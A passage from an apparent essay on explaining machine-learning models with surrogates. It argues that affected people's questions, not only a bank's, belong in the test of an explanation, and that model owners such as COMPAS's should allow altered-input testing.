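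The views also differ on whose purposes count. A bank that only wants to forecast next month's approvals can use the rule on x1 as long as the features stay correlated. An applicant who follows the same rule may raise x1 and still be refused. If the bank alone chooses the purpose, the surrogate passes the test. People's purposes should determine which questions an explanation has to answer and how much error is tolerable, but not whether an answer is correct. If a decision seriously affects someone, the test should include her questions even if the bank has no use for the answers.

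Someone also has to show that the surrogate's domain is adequate. Mittelstadt and colleagues want clearly documented limits, which in practice leaves this to whoever supplies the surrogate. Rudin, in criticizing ProPublica, likewise puts the burden on those who claim to have explained a model. But ProPublica was an outsider working from recorded scores and could not run COMPAS on hypothetical defendants. If critics had to prove their case without that access, secrecy would protect a model from criticism. A fairer rule would require anyone who offers an explanation to state its domain and how to test it, and require the model's owner to let them run the model on the altered inputs the test needs.
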